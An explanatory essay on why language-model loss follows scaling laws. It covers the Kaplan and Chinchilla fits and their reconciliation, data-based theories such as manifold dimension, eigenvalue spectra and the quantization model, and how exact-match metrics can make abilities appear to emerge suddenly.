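# Why language models improved with scale, and how much superposition (over-encoding) explains

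## What has to be explained: the scaling laws of 2020 to 2022

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Larger models, trained on more text, make better predictions, and the improvement follows simple formulas called scaling laws. Researchers found these formulas by training hundreds of models of different sizes and plotting the results. They still disagree about why the formulas hold. One explanation concerns how a network packs information into its internal vectors, and judging it requires knowing exactly what was measured.

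### Loss, size and power laws

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. Below, "loss" means the average over many positions, also known as cross-entropy, measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 13.5%.

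No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example. The lowest possible loss is the entropy rate of the text, which depends on the data and not on the model (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026). This minimum is called the irreducible loss, and any loss above it is reducible.

Almost all these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The number of dimensions in a vector is the width, m, and the number of layers is the depth, ℓ. Excluding the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors, the number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × ℓ × m². A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 thus has about 1.5 billion parameters.

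A quantity that follows a power law in x has the form c/x^a. The exponent a sets how fast the quantity falls as x grows, and the coefficient c sets its size. Every doubling of x cuts the quantity by the same fraction, so each cut requires adding twice as much x as the one before. On logarithmic axes, its graph is a straight line.

### Two studies, two recipes

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data were plentiful, the loss fell as 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N lowered the loss by about 5%. When data were the constraint, the loss fell as 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The shape of the network hardly mattered at fixed N. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288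 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Any theory that attributes the whole gain to width has to account for that result.

The same study also covered how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, one should make the model more than five times larger and not quite double the data. Developers followed this advice when they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

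Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a different optimal split of compute between parameters and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the split in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any training run reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. The three methods estimated that the optimal number of parameters, N, grows as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

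To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, though its larger training set may have contained some of them. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

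### Why the recipes differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs ended with the step size still large and the loss higher than it needed to be.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann had proposed, turned out to be a minor factor. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of the two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. (Kaplan's group had also measured a raw exponent of 0.88, before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.) Counting the computation in the language-model head, the last matrix, which turns a vector into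 a score for every token, lowered the 0.84 to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size, with no learning-rate decay, lowered it to 0.50.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the disagreement with algebra. When they applied the Chinchilla formula to the model sizes of the 2020 study and left out the embedding parameters, the exponent for N rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. The embedding table holds a large share of a small network's parameters, about half when the other parameters total 10 million. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute. The two studies therefore disagreed mostly because of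 parameter counting and training details, which shows that a measured exponent depends on what one counts.

### The formula

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses has since become the usual starting point for theory:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

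Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. Lacking the raw data, they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. Their constants, with standard errors, differ noticeably from the originals:

| | 2022 fit | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (± 0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (± 124.58) |
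| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (± 0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (± 1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (± 0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The 2022 paper rounded these values to 1.69, 406.4, 0.34, 410.7 and 0.28. Rounding β alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A more serious problem was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. The recipe has also passed other checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and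 that the choice makes no meaningful difference to the results.

With α = 0.35, doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^−0.35, or 0.78, a cut of about 22%. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.45, a cut of about 55%. With the replication's constants, the term is 0.36 nats at 1 billion parameters, 0.16 at 10 billion and 0.07 at 100 billion. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because most of it is irreducible. For Chinchilla, the same constants give 1.82 nats of irreducible loss, 0.08 for limited model size and 0.08 for limited data. Doubling the model's size would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats, under 1% of the total.

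The compute-optimal split between parameters and data follows from the same equation. For a fixed compute budget C, D = C/(6N), so increasing N shrinks the parameter term and raises the data term. Their sum is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). That exponent is 0.46 with the original constants and 0.51 with the corrected ones. If α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

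### What a missing floor does to the exponent

The exponent for model size was 0.076 in 2020 and about 0.34 in 2022. Most of that gap comes from how the loss was fitted. Kaplan's group fitted a power law to the whole loss, with no separate term for the part that cannot be reduced. They knew the trend had to level off eventually, because language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

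Suppose the true curve is L = E + A/N^α. Its slope on logarithmic axes is α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L. With the replication's constants and unlimited data, about half the loss is reducible at 10 million parameters, and the slope is 0.17. At 1 billion parameters, the reducible share is 16% and the slope is 0.057. A straight line fitted to this curve gives some average of these slopes, which is well below the true 0.35 and depends on which model sizes the researcher trained. Only the excess over the floor, L − E, gives a straight line. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) plotted this excess for other kinds of data, but showed only the full loss for language.

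*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make fitted exponents too small by more than a factor of two. In its example, which used six models from the public Pythia family, the factor was just under two, and the fit without the irreducible loss had almost ten times the squared error. The same distortion affects the law for compute. The 2020 study gave an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose constants one uses. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from the Chinchilla formula and fitted them as the 2020 study did, using small models, leaving out the irreducible loss and not counting embeddings. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

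Nobody can measure the floor directly, so it has to be estimated in the same fit as the exponents, and an error in one causes errors in the other. The corrected Chinchilla constants have a higher floor than the original ones and a data term that falls faster. They put the Chinchilla model's reducible loss at 0.16 nats, compared with 0.23 under the original constants. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte on 512-byte passages. The best model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. If that estimate of the floor is right, only about 7% of the model's loss on such short passages can still be removed.

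Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* how loosely the data can constrain the constants. They fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. Poor optimization caused part of this spread, but better optimization does not eliminate it. On one artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

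The form of the equation is also open to doubt. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found values of β from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, with a much smaller error than the single formula gives. Some improvement was certain, because separate fits have many more constants to adjust, but it may still be a mistake to treat β as one number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, which seems right. The fall in loss is certain, and the even split between parameters and data is nearly certain. The second decimal of an exponent is still in doubt, so predicting it correctly is only modest evidence for a theory.

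### Three questions

"Why do larger models do better?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

To explain why loss falls as a model grows, we have to identify something that a large network does and a small one either cannot do or does with more errors. The large network might store more facts and patterns, or store the same ones more accurately.

*Why does the loss fall at this rate?* More room for patterns would explain why the loss falls, but not why the curve is close to a power law, or why α is near 0.35 and not 0.1 or 1. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Many theories have been proposed since, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) sorts them into two camps. The larger one traces the exponents to power laws already present in the data, such as the frequencies of words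 or skills. Liu and Gore belong to the other, which holds that general properties of the network fix the exponents regardless of the data. They point out that the two published values of β, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to one third, but this is weak evidence given the state of the fits.

*Why do scores on downstream tasks rise?* A downstream task is a test, such as arithmetic or question answering, scored by something other than next-token loss. The 2020 study cautioned that smooth gains in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and that nobody had shown the gains would carry over to useful tasks. For example, by the replication's formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla should differ by about 0.03 nats, little more than 1%, yet their MMLU scores were 7.6 points apart. The two models also differed slightly in optimizer and data mix. Explaining the loss does not yet explain this gap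 in scores.

Superposition is a possible answer to the first two questions. Features are properties of the input, usually pictured as directions in a model's internal space. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The overlap causes errors, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposed that loss falls with model size because a wider model has room to reduce the overlap.

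Some people call superposition over-encoding, and the word has that meaning here. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) gave the name Over-Encoding to an unrelated method for enlarging a model's input vocabulary.

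## 2020 to 2024: explanations that start from the structure of the data

Between 2020 and 2024, most theories attributed the scaling laws to the structure of the data. On this view, the data determine how much a network gains from added capacity. A few patterns in text are common and many are rare, so a larger model can always learn more, but each increase in size helps less. To describe the data, some theories used the dimension of a surface, others the eigenvalues of a matrix, and others the frequencies of separate skills.

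### Fitting a surface in small pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated training as curve fitting in many dimensions. An image or a passage of text is a long list of numbers, but the lists that occur in practice fill only a thin surface in the space of possible lists. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

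Suppose that a network cuts this surface into cells of side s and fits a simple function inside each one. A d-dimensional cube of side 1 holds 1/s^d cells. If each cell uses up a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to 1/s^d, and s is proportional to 1/N^(1/d). Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged, and such networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Across one cell, a smooth function departs from its best linear fit by an amount proportional to s². Mean squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴. So is the excess cross-entropy, which grows as the square of a small error in the predictions. Putting these together:

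L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

The exponent α is then 4/d. Halving the size of the cells cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about a thousand times as many when d is 10. When d is high, the loss falls slowly as models grow, but it keeps falling over a huge range of model sizes, which is how Sharma and Kaplan explained why the power laws last so long. Strictly, 4/d is a lower bound on α, because a network can improve faster if the function it is learning is unusually simple.

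The theory predicted the results well in experiments where they controlled the dimension. They built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the students' last hidden layer, and 4/α came out close to d. When they replaced squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts. They also added together the outputs of a teacher with three inputs and another with six. A network can fit the two parts separately, so the harder part should determine the exponent, and the exponent did match that of the six-input teacher alone. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, also fitted the theory well.

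Language models did not fit the equality α = 4/d, where α is the scaling exponent and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 makes 4/α about 53, but the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters gave a dimension of at least 90. This satisfies the bound α ≥ 4/d, though Sharma and Kaplan admitted that equality would have been more exciting. The estimate of d is also uncertain, because their method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions, and the tokens of a single 1,024-token passage gave a dimension of only about 7. The mismatch grows when the irreducible loss is subtracted, as the derivation requires, because α is then near 0.35 and 4/α is about 11. A dimension of 90 guarantees only that α is at least 0.044, which leaves almost all of the observed rate unexplained.

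### Eigenvalues, and two kinds of scaling

Sharma and Kaplan then reached a similar result in a different way, working with a larger group. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) first separated two reasons why the loss might fall as a model or dataset grows.

If the dataset is fixed and the network keeps getting wider, its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and the remaining gap in loss shrinks as 1/width. Likewise, if the model is fixed and the dataset size D grows, the gap shrinks as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues called this variance-limited scaling because the gap shrinks as random variation between networks or between samples of data disappears. The exponent is 1 whatever the data are. In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is effectively unlimited and the other limits performance. The exponent then depends on the data and usually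 lies between 0 and 1.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, judged resolution-limited scaling more relevant to language models because developers keep increasing both parameters and data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) corrected the idea that the two kinds of scaling are separate regimes. In the linear models it analyses, the bottleneck resource always has a resolution-limited exponent, while the other resource has an exponent of 1.

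Linear models show where the resolution-limited exponent comes from. They apply a fixed list of functions to the input and learn only a weight for each. This literature calls the functions features, although they don't have to be found inside a trained network. The functions' covariance matrix records how they vary together across the data. Each eigenvector is an independent pattern of variation, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), and a model with N parameters captures the N largest patterns. The loss is then roughly the sum of the eigenvalues of the patterns it misses, which is proportional to 1/N^a. Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponent for the amount of data and connected it to the earlier theory. If the functions are smooth and the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues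 must fall at least as fast as 1/i^(1+t/d), where t measures the smoothness. If they fall at exactly that rate, a equals t/d, so the exponent is again inversely proportional to d.

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) computed the eigenvalues for two real datasets, CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia text that GPT-2's embedding table had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. Both sets of eigenvalues followed an approximate power law from about the tenth until close to the end. No gap separated useful patterns from noise, so including one more pattern always helped a little.

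But a list of 768 eigenvalues is far too short to support a law that spans billions of parameters. Maloney and colleagues found that a nonlinear network can lengthen the list. Multiplying the images by a random matrix added only zeros to it, but applying ReLU to the results extended the power law, up to the number of functions or the number of examples, whichever was smaller. They then solved exactly for the test loss of a linear regression on random functions of this kind. The loss falls as a power law as either number grows and levels off when the other is too small, much as it does in language models. They called this mechanism "power-law in, power-law out". In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) have since proved a version of this for Gaussian inputs and polynomial activations, where the output keeps the exponent of the input apart from a logarithmic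 correction.

The solvable model had some success beyond the shape of the curve. With suitable regularization, its best split gives equal numbers of functions and training examples, which resembles the even split that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. Its power law breaks down once the model or the dataset outgrows the number of hidden variables that generated the data. Maloney and colleagues chose that number for their artificial data but had no estimate of it for text.

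A random-feature model differs greatly from a transformer because its functions stay fixed during training, whereas a transformer learns its own. Maloney and colleagues' model follows scaling laws without learning features, so they suggested that feature learning is probably not essential to those laws. The rate of improvement may still depend on feature learning, though. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

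### Skills in order of frequency

Neither a surface nor a matrix says much about what a language model knows. A third line of theory replaced them with a list of separate things to learn. Its simplest form is the memorizing learner that Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed. Each example contains one item from an infinite list, and each item has a fixed label. The learner answers correctly if it has seen the item before, and otherwise fails. After D examples, its expected error is the chance that the next item is new:

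error = Σ f_i (1 − f_i)^D

where f_i is the frequency of item i. By then the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies well above 1/D and missed most of the rarer ones. If f_i is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), a pattern known as a Zipf distribution, the error falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). With a = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and with a = 0.1 it is 0.09.

The curve changes with the distribution. If a finite number of items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than anyone observes in large networks. Hutter also tried the word frequencies of a real book. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well for a while, but the error eventually fell faster because the list of words was finite. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning. It also has no parameters to scale.

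Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size and looked for it in real networks. They divided what a network can learn into quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often different quanta are needed follows a power law.

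The scaling law follows in a few lines. Let skill i be needed on a fraction p_i of tokens, with

p_i = 1/(Z × i^(1+a))

where Z is a constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. Assume that each token needs exactly one skill. A model that has the skill incurs an average loss of E on such tokens, and a model that lacks it incurs E + Δ, with the same Δ for every skill. If the model has learned the n most frequent skills, its average loss is

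L = E + Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

For large n, the sum of 1/i^(1+a) over all i above n is close to the integral of 1/x^(1+a) from n to infinity, which is 1/(a × n^a). Therefore

L − E ≈ Δ/(a × Z × n^a)

The exponent is a rather than 1 + a because the loss depends on all the missing skills, not just the next one. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as 1/N^a.

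With a = 0.35, close to the measured exponent for model size, Z is about 3.46. The most common skill is needed on 29% of tokens and the thousandth on about one token in 39,000. Adding up the rest gives:

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3% |
| 100 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% |

Each tenfold increase in skills multiplies the shortfall by about 0.45. A tenfold increase in N has the same effect on the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula. A model has to learn 9,000 more skills to get from the third row to the fourth, but it improves on only 4% of tokens. The 2025 theory of superposition uses the same arithmetic for weak superposition, with stored features in place of skills.

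For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)) and the reducible loss falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)), which is Hutter's exponent. If learning a skill takes a number of training steps inversely proportional to its frequency, the same exponent applies to training time.

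### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfied their assumptions. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three bits, and the network had to classify the number of ones among them as odd or even. The i-th most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.4, so a was 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and the datasets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

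On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the rarest, and the loss averaged over all subtasks followed a smooth power law. Gradual overall progress can therefore consist of many abrupt steps. The exponents fit the theory less well. For training steps, the theory gave 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because the time to learn a subtask grew more slowly than its rarity. When Michaud and colleagues varied a, the exponent for model size was too low at small values of a and too high at large ones.

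Language was harder to fit into the scheme. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The losses did not fall into two groups, solved and unsolved, as they should if every token depended on one skill. Many tokens had a loss near zero, but the rest were spread out, and tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. On a few tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, while on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most tokens depend on many quanta, as height depends on many genes. They conceded that it might be simpler to regard learning as smooth. This concession matters because, with enough quanta per token, the theory can fit almost any gradual curve.

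They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats and computed the gradient for each one, which is the list of numbers that training uses to adjust the parameters. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so they grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a numerical sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

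If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the assumed power law. The Pythia losses had an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. The measured slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the result encouraging. A control experiment was less encouraging, because the same method returned a slope of −1.1 on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4.

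The predicted slope was also uncertain. The theory concerns the reducible loss, but the exponent of 0.083 is too low because it came from a straight-line fit to the whole loss. The exponent is near 0.35 in the Chinchilla formula, so the predicted slope could be anything from −1.08 to −1.35. The clustering result shows that the group sizes fall off at a plausible rate, but it is compatible with that whole range, so it can hardly test the theory's explanation of the exponent.

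Comparing the exponents for model size and data is a cleaner test, since the first should equal a and the second a/(1+a). Michaud and colleagues found the published values too messy to settle the question, but noted that the 2022 Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to this relation than to equality. The corrected Chinchilla constants have since removed that support, because the model-size exponent now implies a data exponent of 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37.

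### Repairs and extensions

The weakest part of the quantization model seems to be its link between a skill's rarity and the time needed to learn it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, where a rare skill produces a proportionately weak signal. Michaud and colleagues had trained their parity networks with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposed a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, and the exponents for steps and parameters are equal, which is closer to the published fits.

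*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) treated the parity task mathematically. Its equations reproduce the sudden drop on each subtask and the smooth power law overall. But as *Position* (2025) explains, the solvable model starts with the skills already built in, makes them mutually exclusive, and gives a model of size N only the N most frequent ones. For model size, this assumes what needs explaining, namely why a small network should end up with the common skills rather than others.

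Another objection is that real skills depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that these quanta often match no recognizable skill, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a dependency graph might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn simple tasks before the composite tasks that use them, an order that frequency alone would not guarantee.

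Dependence can also change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by rules nested inside other rules. In the basic version, the error stays high and then drops along an S-shaped curve instead of following a power law. The number of examples needed to reach the drop grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting.

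*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory, the study of randomly connected clusters, to explain why skills should have power-law frequencies. Its model treats all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and randomly links neighbouring points where the same rule applies to both. With few links, the points form many separate clusters. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law. Above that density, one giant cluster dominates. Brill identified the separate clusters with quanta and the giant one with Sharma and Kaplan's surface, which makes the two theories special cases of one model.

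Under this model, a network that uses its capacity optimally also learns in a different order. It begins with the largest cluster and adds smaller ones while still refining its fit to the first, rather than finishing one skill before starting the next. This looks more like the gradual, overlapping progress seen in language models. The model does not yet match language models quantitatively, though. At the critical density, a ReLU network should have an exponent of about 1, apart from logarithmic factors. Brill expressed this in effective degrees of freedom and left open how they relate to parameters, so nobody can compare it directly with 0.35. The experiments used small artificial datasets.

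The theory is still useful for reasoning about training on the same text several times, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does. Repeating text adds no examples of skills missing from it, so the number of skills learned depends jointly on the number of parameters and the amount of unique text. Increasing model size therefore helps less when unique text is scarce. The Chinchilla formula cannot express this because its parameter term does not depend on D.

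### What should happen when the data change

If the data determines the exponent, changing the data should change the exponent in a predictable direction, and changing the network should matter much less. Improvement should be slower when the data lies on a higher-dimensional surface or when the eigenvalues fall off more gradually. In the quantization model, shifting frequency from common skills to rare ones lowers a and flattens the curve, while making a finite set of skills equally common eliminates the power law.

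Bahri and colleagues tested part of this with image classifiers. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent for data. Merging the 100 classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100, into broader categories had no visible effect, as expected if the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the labels. Two other results were less favourable. The exponent increased with the width of the network up to a critical width, so the data alone did not determine it. The exponent had also been close to 4/d for artificial data, but its relation to the measured dimension was unclear on standard image datasets.

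These theories made hardly any predictions about text that could fail. To make one, a researcher would have had to measure the dimension, the eigenvalues or the frequencies of skills, and then state the exponent before fitting it. Researchers usually fitted the exponent first and inferred the properties of the data from it. For example, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.54 for the amount of molecular data and inferred that the data had an effective dimension of at least 7.4. That calculation assumes that the theory is correct, so no value of the exponent could have been evidence against the theory. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges* still described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood. Researchers did not try to derive the exponents for language from statistics of the text until 2026.

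## 2022 to 2025: how lower loss turns into better task scores

The theories described so far predict how the average loss falls, but not which questions a larger model will start to get right, because the average covers every token in a huge body of text and any one test depends on very few of them. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.1, the probability it typically gives the right answer rises from 5% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00003 nats, too small a change for any scaling-law fit to detect.

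From 2022 onwards, researchers who plotted task scores against model size found that many of the curves were much less regular than the curve for loss. They disagreed about whether the models or the tests caused the irregularity.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered published results in which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored well above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' curve. Many of the results used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question without further training.

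| Task | Model family | Size at which scores rose above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
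| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 had failed on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be why. PaLM, a later Google model, scored above chance without the changes they had proposed. Some techniques worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

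Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could change. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. The researchers suggested better training data as one possible reason. They had no general explanation for the jumps, but they thought a problem with many consecutive steps might need a minimum number of layers, and factual questions might need enough parameters to store the facts.

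### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Consider a test that gives full marks for an answer that matches the correct one exactly, and nothing otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of K tokens

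exact-match score = p^K = e^(−K × loss per token)

Errors are not really independent, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The loss per token roughly halves at each step from the second row to the fourth, as it might in a series of increasingly large models, while the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The model in the first row gets half its tokens right but only about one answer in 1,000, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability.

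The formula also limits how sharp such a jump can be. If the loss per token falls as 1/N^0.35, like the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula, it takes about 67 times as many parameters to get from 0.80 to 0.95. The exact-match score then rises by at most 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in N. A longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The exact-match score therefore stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs fairly quickly, which looks like a sudden jump if researchers test only a few widely spaced model sizes on too few questions. Schaeffer and colleagues named both the sparse model sizes and the shortage of questions as contributing causes.

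Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on problems whose answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

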